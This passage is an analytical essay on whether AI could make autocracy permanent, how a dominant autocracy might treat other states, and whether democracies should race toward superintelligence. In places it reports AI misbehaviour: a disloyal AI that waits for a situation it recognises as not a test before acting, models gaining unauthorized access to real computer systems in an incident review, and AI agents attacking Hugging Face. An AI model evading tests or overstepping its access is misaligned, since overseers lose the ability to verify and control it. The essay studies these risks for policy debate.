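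Forethought expects that testers at least as capable as the AI would notice any clue it could use to recognize a test. But it admits that some situations may be impossible to simulate, and that a disloyal AI could wait for one of them before acting. The real death of a regime's leader might be one such situation.

### Handing over the police and the army

A risk that is low for an AI company could be far too high for a regime that wanted to last for centuries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on people and software to monitor the models. It lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. If a regime replaced its soldiers with AI, a shared error could affect every unit on the same day. The ruler could give human officers the power to shut the machines down, but those officers could also use that power in a coup. An autocrat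 therefore cannot remove the danger from human subordinates without relying more on alignment.

Autocracies may also be slower to find out what their AI has done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases of unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic came across a fourth while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Engineers who feared punishment for reporting bad news would have had good reason to stop after the first search.

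These failures involved AI built in 2026, and later AI may be much easier to control. They are better evidence that automating an army in the next few years would be reckless than that nobody could ever do it safely.

### Old aims in new circumstances

People can keep the words of a rule and still change its meaning. In 1896 the US Supreme Court decided that the Constitution's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation on trains. In 1954 it decided that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. An AI judge would also face questions of interpretation. If its orders were to keep the Communist Party in power, it might have to decide whether a digital copy of a dead party leader was still a member.

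Forethought proposes that copies of the judge that know less about a case check the reasoning of those that know more. If the copies cannot agree, the regime can choose an option that is imperfect but certainly not disastrous. It can train simpler AI to filter out troublesome arguments before they reach the judges. In the extreme case, it can ban philosophy and new technology so that hard questions seldom arise. Even a confused set of values might last if nobody could examine it.

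Forethought considers it possible that clear thinking tends to lead everyone to similar moral conclusions. If so, a cruel regime whose AI kept reasoning about ethics might become kinder, and it could keep its original aims only by banning further reflection.

A tyranny might need to preserve very little, however. Its AI could stop following the founders' ideology and still prevent anyone from removing the rulers. Keeping the rulers in power is a much simpler aim than an ideology, and it would not require the AI to interpret every unusual case as the founders would have.

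### Rulers who want something else

A perfectly loyal AI might also fail to hold a regime's aims fixed, because later rulers may want different things and a living ruler can change his mind. The Indian emperor Ashoka, according to his own inscriptions, was so horrified by the slaughter in his conquest of Kalinga around 261 BC that he turned away from wars of conquest.

Giving an AI instructions that nobody could alter would prevent changes to the regime's aims, but few founders may be willing to give up the power to correct their own mistakes. If they keep that power, their successors will inherit it, and one of them could use it to free the country.

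But many policy changes would leave the people no freer. The Chinese Communist Party welcomed businesspeople without allowing anyone to vote it out. People who rise to the top of an autocracy usually want to keep power, whatever else they disagree about. A regime might therefore remain an autocracy through many rulers, even if each had a different program.

### Whether a frozen society could survive

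Forethought argues that a society that avoided all change could still cope with a new disease or an asteroid, because AI cannot catch human diseases and could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust blocked the sun for several years. It cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, a society would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. A well-prepared AI government should do better, though its human subjects might not be as safe.

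Economic decline would not necessarily end such a regime either. Caplan argues that a regime without rivals can survive stagnation. It could keep the same AI for thousands of years and let its people stay poor.

An autocracy that still had rivals would have to keep replacing its AI with more capable systems, or it might become as vulnerable as Tokugawa Japan was when the American warships arrived. If it did this once a year, and each replacement had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the regime's aims, the chance that those aims survived a thousand replacements would be about 37 percent. A regime that ruled the world would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could stop after the first replacement.

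## What an autocratic hegemon would do to other states

An autocracy that nobody could overthrow might still treat other countries mildly. The last premise in the argument for racing is that the winner would keep using its power in very bad ways. Whether it would do so depends on its aims as well as its strength. For example, only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, but Belgium had no reason to fear them.

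### From dependence to direct rule

Foreign domination can mean very different things for the people living under it. From 1940 onwards, the Soviet Union's neighbors experienced several of them:

- Commercial and technical dependence. A country governs itself but relies on the hegemon for technology it cannot easily replace. The Chinese company Huawei, for example, has built about 70 percent of Africa's 5G networks.
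- A veto over foreign policy. Finland kept its elections and private businesses during the Cold War but took care not to offend Moscow. In 1958 the Soviet Union objected to a new Finnish government, withdrew its ambassador and halted trade talks. The government fell within months.
- Tribute or territorial gains. The hegemon takes land or money and leaves the rest of the country alone. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory in the 1940s and paid reparations until 1952.
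- Client regimes. Local rulers govern, but only with the hegemon's approval. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet tanks crushed the revolt, killing about 2,500 Hungarians.
- Direct rule. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and deported more than 200,000 of their people.
- A worldwide surveillance state. AI watches everyone on earth for the hegemon and helps it punish opponents. This has no precedent, though the police system in Xinjiang resembles it on a regional scale.

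Stalin treated Finland far better than he treated Estonia, which is only about 80 kilometers away across the sea. One reason was that the Finnish army had inflicted enormous losses on Soviet troops. Such losses might not have deterred an attacker with an army of machines.

### Motives for restraint and ambition

Ruling foreigners has usually been expensive, which is one of the most dependable reasons for restraint. AI could remove that reason. A common rule of thumb is that suppressing an insurgency takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying the United States would take about 6.8 million people, more than three times the number in China's active armed forces. Occupying every country outside China would take almost 140 million. But if AI and robots did 99 percent of the work, 1.4 million people could occupy all of those countries.

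Fear can make a regime want to dominate others even if conquest brings no profit. In *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, Beckley and Brands (2022) argue that China's rulers feel unsafe in a world led by democracies, partly because revolts spread from one country to another. Soon after the Arab uprisings of 2011, Xi Jinping privately told President Obama that China was a target of "color revolutions". Beckley and Brands think China now tries to prevent democracy abroad to protect the regime at home. AI has added to its rulers' fears. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) quotes China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who warned that hostile forces were using fake videos and AI-generated text to spread political rumors.

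A frightened regime might relax after winning, because no foreign government could threaten it. But Caplan argues that communist leaders lost their faith because they saw freer countries. If he is right, the more rulers wanted their regime to last forever, the stronger their motive would be to end freedom abroad, so that their successors would not lose faith in the same way.

Nationalism can limit a regime's ambitions to land it considers its own, or expand them to other people's countries, as it did under Hitler. Ideology also affects these ambitions. Soviet communism was meant for all humanity, but Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, doubts that other countries could copy the Chinese model, because it relies on a bureaucratic tradition about 3,000 years old. Even so, Xi claimed in 2021 that China had created "a new model for human advancement" (quoted in *A world unsafe for democracy?*).

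A change of ruler can also change how a hegemon behaves. Stalin kept troops in eastern Austria until he died, and in 1955 his successors withdrew them in return for Austrian neutrality. But a year later Khrushchev, one of those successors, sent tanks into Hungary.

### What China says it wants

In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programs over five years. Shortly before the speech, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed an agreement with China to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. One consultant saw the organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains.

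Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank in Beijing, was blunter at a forum in Malaysia that September. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao was not speaking as a government official, so the remark is not a statement of policy. He was warning against American dominance, and his remark leaves open whether China itself wants to dominate AI.

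In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) studied official language more systematically, using 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They conclude that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and is more concerned with stability at home than with expansion. They argue that most of these aims go back at least to the nineteenth century and have not grown with China's power.

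Public statements are weak evidence of such aims. A reader commenting on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the study, points out that Napoleonic France and Imperial Japan rarely announced that they wanted to dominate others. Official Chinese statements would probably look much the same whether or not China had that ambition. The post argues that China teaches its peaceful message to its own schoolchildren, which makes the message politically damaging to contradict. But the damage would be smaller if AI let the regime ignore or reshape public opinion.

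Other scholars criticized the study in letters published as *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). One objection is that counting references to "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing uses when it criticizes America. Another is that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has become more willing to take risks as it has grown stronger. The second objection matters more here because winning an AI race would make China much stronger.

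### Two readings of China's aims

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss thinks China wants a world that is safe for autocracy. APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, an account of a talk she gave at Stanford, says the Communist Party cares most about its own survival. The Party refuses to compromise over Taiwan because nationalists at home would punish weakness, but it is more flexible on matters they care less about. It has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because it fears sanctions more than it values solidarity with another autocracy. Weiss accepts that China's success makes autocracy more attractive elsewhere, but says China's strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world".

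Doshi (2021) uses Chinese Communist Party documents in *The long game* to argue that China wants to replace the United States as the world's leading power. By his account, China spent 1989 to 2008 weakening American power over it, then built up its own influence in Asia, and has more recently begun to do both worldwide. If it succeeded, American troops might leave Japan and South Korea, and Taiwan would come under Beijing's control. China would dominate Asia and have "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, which might later extend to rich countries. Doshi expects this order to be more coercive than the American one.

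Even in Doshi's account, China mostly seeks other states' dependence, vetoes over their foreign policy and some territory. Neither he nor Weiss describes a China that wants to govern distant countries such as France, but both are describing a country that has to reckon with American power. Beckley and Brands argue that rising states discover vital interests in places they could not reach before, and a China that had won an AI race decisively could reach everywhere. Its current aims are therefore only a partial guide to what it would want after such a victory.

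### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the South China Sea

China's treatment of Hong Kong shows that a promise of restraint may not hold. In 1984 China agreed with Britain that the city would keep its own system for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2020, after mass protests, Beijing imposed a national security law, and in 2024 a court jailed 45 opposition figures over an unofficial primary election. The city kept its currency, low taxes and stock exchange.

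Taiwan's 23 million people have elected their president since 1996. China claims the island, has never ruled out taking it by force, and regularly holds military exercises around it. Beckley and Brands argue that a prosperous Chinese democracy disproves the Communist Party's claim that democracy does not suit Chinese culture. If so, Beijing has a reason beyond territory to want control of Taiwan.

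In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. China ignored the ruling. It has put runways and missiles on artificial islands, and its coast guard has repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine boats. But China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and Weiss notes that it has compromised on some of its land borders.

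Farther away, China has mostly used economic pressure. After Australia called for an international investigation into the origins of Covid in 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. It spared iron ore, which its steel mills needed. Many Australian exporters found other customers, and China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024. If China had dominated the world economy, it could have told those customers not to buy.

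This record fits both readings, since China has been harshest towards places it claims as its own. That is somewhat reassuring for Australia and Brazil, but not for Taiwan.

### Selling surveillance to other governments

A hegemon can also make people abroad less free by helping their own rulers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell this technology to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. This bias did not appear in China's other high-tech exports or in American sales of surveillance AI.

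Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair at the same time. This doesn't prove that the technology made the elections less fair, because a government frightened by unrest may both buy surveillance AI and rig elections.

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to measuring the effect. They examined 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and used countries without such projects to estimate how much repression each recipient would otherwise have had. In autocracies, Huawei's equipment led to more online surveillance, internet shutdowns, blocked websites and repression of people for what they posted. In democracies it had no such effect, probably because courts, journalists and campaigners limited how governments used it.

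The two studies differ on whether China favors autocracies as customers. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects depended on market size, demand for cheap networks and earlier Chinese aid, not on the type of government. Both findings could be right, since every country needs phone networks but facial recognition is especially useful to police. CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* points out that the evidence is incomplete because many contracts are secret.

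Gagliardone (2020) found that Chinese finance had not made African countries more authoritarian. This is consistent with the Huawei results if the technology mainly helps existing autocrats repress people more efficiently. Many governments want such help. The analyst Paul Scharre, cited in Democracy Digest's *How AI became the autocrats’ new toolkit*, says that China is not forcing its model on an unwilling world. Sales of this technology can entrench local dictators without giving Beijing control over them, though Beijing would gain some control if it could secretly read or switch off the systems.

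Chinese AI models might also spread the party's values without conquest. Chinese rules require the models to uphold "core socialist values", and Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, worries that cheap models will carry those values abroad. But other countries might retrain the models to suit themselves. Drexel himself gives the example of the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control and China turned into a tool of censorship.

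### What earlier hegemons did

Doshi lists three ways a hegemon controls other states: force, rewards and legitimacy. In Eastern Europe the Soviet Union relied mostly on force. At first it stripped factories and took reparations, but later it supplied cheap oil and gas, which made the empire expensive. When Gorbachev made clear in 1989 that he would not send troops, the client regimes fell within months.

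The United States relied more on rewards and legitimacy after 1945. Western European governments asked for its protection, and when France told American troops to leave in 1966, they left. Yet the United States also helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and supported dictators on several continents. Living under a democratic hegemon did not guarantee freedom, although American journalists and members of Congress later exposed many of these operations.

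Drexel gives the example of Britain, whose institutions, law and language spread with its industrial power. Around 1900, Britain ruled almost 300 million Indians with about 1,000 senior civil servants and 75,000 British soldiers. It could do so only because many more Indians worked for it as soldiers, police officers and clerks.

None of these powers ruled the whole world, and all of them needed local people to cooperate. A hegemon with loyal AI might not need that cooperation. If it had no use for its subjects' labor, it might leave them alone, but nineteenth-century American settlers, who mostly wanted Native Americans' land rather than their labor, drove them off it. The Soviet case is more encouraging. That empire ended when its ruler decided not to use force, and a ruler with an AI army could make the same decision.

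### Several autocracies, none of them dominant

Several autocracies might permanently repress their own people without any one dominating the others. Amodei fears such a world of rival blocs. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology, and he writes that the Chinese people themselves are most likely to suffer from it.

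This is more likely than world domination because it requires neither a disarming nuclear strike nor the suppression of foreign AI projects. But a democratic lead in AI would not by itself prevent it. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and to treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity. Weiss thinks the two sides could coexist if both stopped interfering in each other's societies. If insecurity is what makes China's rulers aggressive, Amodei's policy could make them more dangerous abroad. Weiss's policy would avoid that risk but leave people inside China with less outside help.

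A world of several autocracies would probably be less stable than a single world regime. Suppose there are three, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming free each year, independently of the others. Each would have a 61 percent chance of lasting a century, but the chance that all three last that long is only 22 percent. The first to become free could shelter exiles from the others and show their leaders a different way to live. Rivalry would also force each regime to keep replacing its AI, at some risk to its aims each time.

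### Who would lose their freedom, and for how long

The outcomes differ in who would lose their freedom as well as in how long the loss would last:

| Outcome | Who loses most | Would it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial and technical dependence | Governments and companies | Probably not, if another supplier appears |
| Veto over foreign policy | Governments, more than citizens | Only while the hegemon stays much stronger |
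| Tribute or territorial gains | Taxpayers and people in the lost territory | Payments can stop, but the land may never come back |
| Client regimes | Everyone in the client states | Perhaps, if the client has its own AI police and can outlast the hegemon |
| Direct rule | The conquered peoples | Potentially, for as long as the regime lasts and wants to keep them |
| Worldwide surveillance state | Everyone, including most of the hegemon's own people | Potentially, because no free country would be left to help |
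| Several autocratic blocs | People inside the blocs | Potentially for them, but not for any democracies that survive outside |

The milder outcomes could turn into the worse ones. A hegemon that asked only for trade concessions would still have the power to demand more, and its next ruler might use it. If each new ruler had a 10 percent chance of wanting to govern other countries directly, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one of the first ten would want to. A later ruler might free those countries, as Gorbachev did in Eastern Europe, but could not undo the deaths that had already occurred.

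## Whether the risk of permanence justifies racing

Defenders of racing believe that a democracy can restore any liberty it gives up to win, while people under a dominant autocracy could never regain theirs. Neither claim is certain, and AI affects both whether a democracy could restore its liberties and whether an autocracy would last.

### When a democracy can repair itself

Democracies sometimes make up for their own abuses. In 1942 the American government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted each survivor $20,000. Many of those interned had died by then, but redress was possible because elections, courts and a free press had survived the war.

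A race to superintelligence could damage democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence compatible with democracy would have to answer to those institutions and refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. Designing one would require political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time for the philosophy and ethics. They also suspect that nothing could effectively limit so much power, in which case the best result might be an enlightened despot.

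The symmetry objection to racing is that if AI can make tyranny permanent, it can do so in whichever country wins. If an American president or the head of an AI company used the winning system to seize power, they might be even harder to overthrow than a dictator in Beijing. The United States might already have used AI to disarm its rivals, leaving no foreign country strong enough to rescue the American people.

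Defenders of racing can reply that the two dangers are not equally likely, because a democracy that won would first have to become an autocracy, against opposition from judges, generals, journalists, state governments and rival companies. This reply is weaker the more likely a takeover at home would be.

### A rough calculation

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose that if democracies do not race, an autocracy has a 40 percent chance of taking the lead in AI. If it takes the lead, it has a 20 percent chance of gaining decisive power as a result. If it gains that power, it has a 50 percent chance of using it to dominate other countries, and that domination has a 30 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. The chance of permanent autocratic domination would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.2 percent.

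If racing halves the chance that the autocracy leads, the total risk falls by 0.6 percentage points, to 0.6 percent. But racing increases the overall risk if it adds more than 0.6 points from other outcomes that are equally bad and lasting, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship that began in a democracy.

Other people would choose very different figures:

| | Illustration | A doubter | A believer |
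|---|---|---|---|
| The autocracy leads | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Its lead is decisive | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| It dominates others | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Its domination lasts | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| All four happen | 1.2% | 0.03% | 12.6% |
| Risk removed by racing | 0.6 points | 0.015 points | 6.3 points |

The believer's total is 420 times the doubter's, although no single figure differs between them by more than a factor of 12. The believer could accept a race that added 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, while the doubter should reject one that added even a 1 in 5,000 chance.

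The illustrative figures can also show how much a takeover at home would matter. Assume a democracy leads whenever the autocracy does not, and a lead is equally likely to be decisive for either. Without a race, the autocracy has an 8 percent chance of gaining decisive power and the democracy has a 12 percent chance. With a race, the chances are 4 and 16 percent. Suppose a democracy that gains decisive power without racing has a 5 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship. Racing then makes a dictatorship with decisive power less likely only if a democracy that gains such power by racing has less than about a 29 percent chance of becoming one.

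The 29 percent threshold does not depend on how likely a dictator is to last, as long as that likelihood is the same for foreign and domestic dictators. Evidence that AI could make tyranny permanent therefore makes the outcome more important but does not show whether a democracy should race. Because the threshold is high, the symmetry objection defeats the case for racing on these figures only if a takeover at home is quite likely or racing brings other dangers.

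Estimating the four figures separately may give an answer that is too low, because very fast AI progress would raise several of them at once. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of very fast progress, which would give a lead a 65 percent chance of being decisive and the resulting domination a 75 percent chance of lasting. With slower progress, those chances are 5 and 15 percent. The averages are still 20 and 30 percent, but the overall chance rises from 1.2 to 2.55 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the case of very fast progress. Katzke and Futerman think developers are also most likely to lose control of AI in that case, so both an autocratic victory and a race become more dangerous.

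### How much a small chance of endless tyranny matters

Defenders of racing can accept that the probability is low. If a tyranny would last a million years, reducing its chance by 0.6 percentage points prevents 6,000 years of tyranny on average. A few years of intrusive surveillance at home, or even a terrible war that humanity survived, may seem a much smaller harm.

But the same multiplication applies to the risks of racing. Human extinction is permanent too, and if racing made it one percentage point more likely, the million years would count against racing. Enormous stakes can justify temporary harm, but they can't settle a choice between two permanent disasters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might destroy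 the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Someone who thinks endless tyranny is worse than extinction will weigh the two risks differently.

Small probabilities are also very hard to estimate. Suppose racing adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction and removes 0.6 points of risk elsewhere. Someone who guessed that it added only 0.5 points would wrongly conclude that racing lowers the total risk.

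### Restraint when each side fears the other

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and a takeover at home as successive barriers that a country must get past to win the race. A country with an 80 percent chance of clearing each one would clear all three only about half the time. Secrecy would not remove the danger of war, because rivals who cannot steal the research have more reason to attack. If they can steal it, the lead disappears.

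A government might race despite the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. Suppose the United States estimates that risk at 10 percent. It also estimates that if it does not build a superintelligence, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will choose the 10 percent risk. But China can reason the same way, and both countries would be safer if neither built one.

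Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They give each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is low because they consider racing very dangerous even for the winner. If racing alone were worth 9 points, a government should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

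Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a game that favors racing. A country gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the value of both racing to 1, because of the risks, and the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. Racing alone is now worth no more than shared restraint. But a government that cannot influence its rival should still race, since it does just as well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races.

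The philosophers reply that governments can influence whether their rivals race. Starting a race may convince a rival that it has to join in, while deterrence and agreements can discourage it from racing. The philosophers take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes safety work less useful. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model achieve little if its developer is unwilling to stop. Defenders of racing answer that safety researchers need better models, both to study and to use in their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this, but point out that better models cannot negotiate a treaty or make a legislature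 act faster.

Aschenbrenner thought a lead could make AI safer, because a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to gain time for work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, object that this assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration has such concern for safety. They see three dangers in a race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They are unsure whether a race would start a war, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

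### Why countries might race at an expected loss

Even a government that understood these risks might race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two identical countries that can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and then gives its owner a prize of V. If it is not safe, it causes a disaster that costs each country D, including the one that waited. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize, so the expected results are:

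Country that goes first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Country that goes second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term, D, is the same for both countries, so it cancels out when a government compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which countries deploy the AI even though they expect a net loss.

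Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, a disaster causes a loss of 100 and the prize is worth 10. The country that goes first expects to lose 13, but the one that goes second expects to lose 20, so both try to go first. They would race for any prize worth more than 1.25, even though going first has an expected loss unless the prize is worth at least 26.25. If the disaster were ten times worse, that break-even value would rise to 251.25, but countries would still race for any prize worth more than 1.25.

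Fear of permanent tyranny would make the problem worse by giving countries another reason to race. In the simplest version of Tan's model, a country gets nothing if its rival wins with a safe AI. If it instead expected permanent subjection, it might race just to stop its rival, even if winning were worth nothing in itself. A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium".

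The weak point of Tan's model is that it compares going first only with going second, and leaves out the outcome in which neither country deploys the AI. That suits two countries that are about to finish building it and have no way to trust each other. It is less convincing for the years before, when one country's restraint might encourage the other's. Tan discusses a RAND model of that earlier stage, in which restraint by both sides can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first.

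Tan's main remedies are to penalize countries for deploying unsafe AI and to share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser about 49 percent of the prize would stop countries from deploying the AI before doing so benefited them jointly. Inspections would ease the race in its early stages, but might start a sprint once one side saw that the other was nearly finished.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several company leaders called for slower development, but neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to it.

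### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI development without halting it, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

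Amodei's fear of China limits how much time the plan can gain. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead is seven months, Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, using all of it would gain seven months, not a year or two. To gain more, the United States would have to extend its lead or get China to slow down too.

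Amodei wants to slow AI development while limiting China's progress. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers remotely. China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Chinese researchers told the state-run *Global Times* that he wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. They have a point, because China has little reason to slow down if the United States would use the time to move further ahead.

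American critics of Amodei's plan complained that it would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, writes that a country could win the race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. The plan would require that someone can withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once anyone can download it. Users downloaded China's open Qwen models three billion times in six months. Those downloads give China commercial influence, but whether a loss would be permanent depends much more on the race to superintelligence.

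*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could therefore use part of this advantage for safety and still keep up. Slowing down might also set a laboratory back less than it seems, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release.

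Espionage is the main weakness in this argument. If China can steal American models and methods, it can erase the lead without matching America's compute. Parrack therefore recommends using the extra time to protect the laboratories from spies as well as to make AI safer. The compute advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but instead criticizes Amodei because the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". In his September essay, Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units, and that the essay does not explain how a better model would supply them. The criticism is fair, although Amodei had described more of the steps in January.

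Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while expecting Chinese AI to obey Beijing. But Amodei warns that Chinese projects could either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate others, and it is consistent to worry about both. A more serious warning is that a huge American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. China might then attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

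In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggesting laws requiring risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said in December that he would support a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

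### Alternatives to racing

Racing is only one way to reduce the 1.2 percent risk in the illustration. Halving any of the four figures would halve the risk. For example, making a rival's lead half as likely to be decisive would reduce the risk as much as making the rival half as likely to lead.

| Response | What it makes less likely | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Racing as fast as possible | An autocracy taking the lead | War, loss of control or a takeover at home |
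| Slowing down but keeping a lead | An autocracy taking the lead, and accidents with AI | Spies or faster rivals could erase the lead |
| Denying chips | An autocracy taking the lead | China could make its own chips and refuse to cooperate |
| Strengthening deterrents | A lead becoming decisive | Forces on higher alert could start a war by accident |
| Negotiating limits | Anyone gaining decisive power | The other side could cheat |

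A government can choose some of these policies and reject others, though people often treat them all as part of the race. It can restrict chip sales without relaxing its own safety rules. It can make submarines harder to find and power grids harder to attack, which would help whether its AI was ahead or slightly behind. Racing and negotiating are the hardest to combine, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to doubt any promise of restraint.

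Negotiated limits would need inspections that both sides trusted. Katzke and Futerman think these are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. But in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe the science of verification as undeveloped. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Singer thinks Beijing's opposition may weaken if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

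Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail. Whoever deployed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards cooperation.
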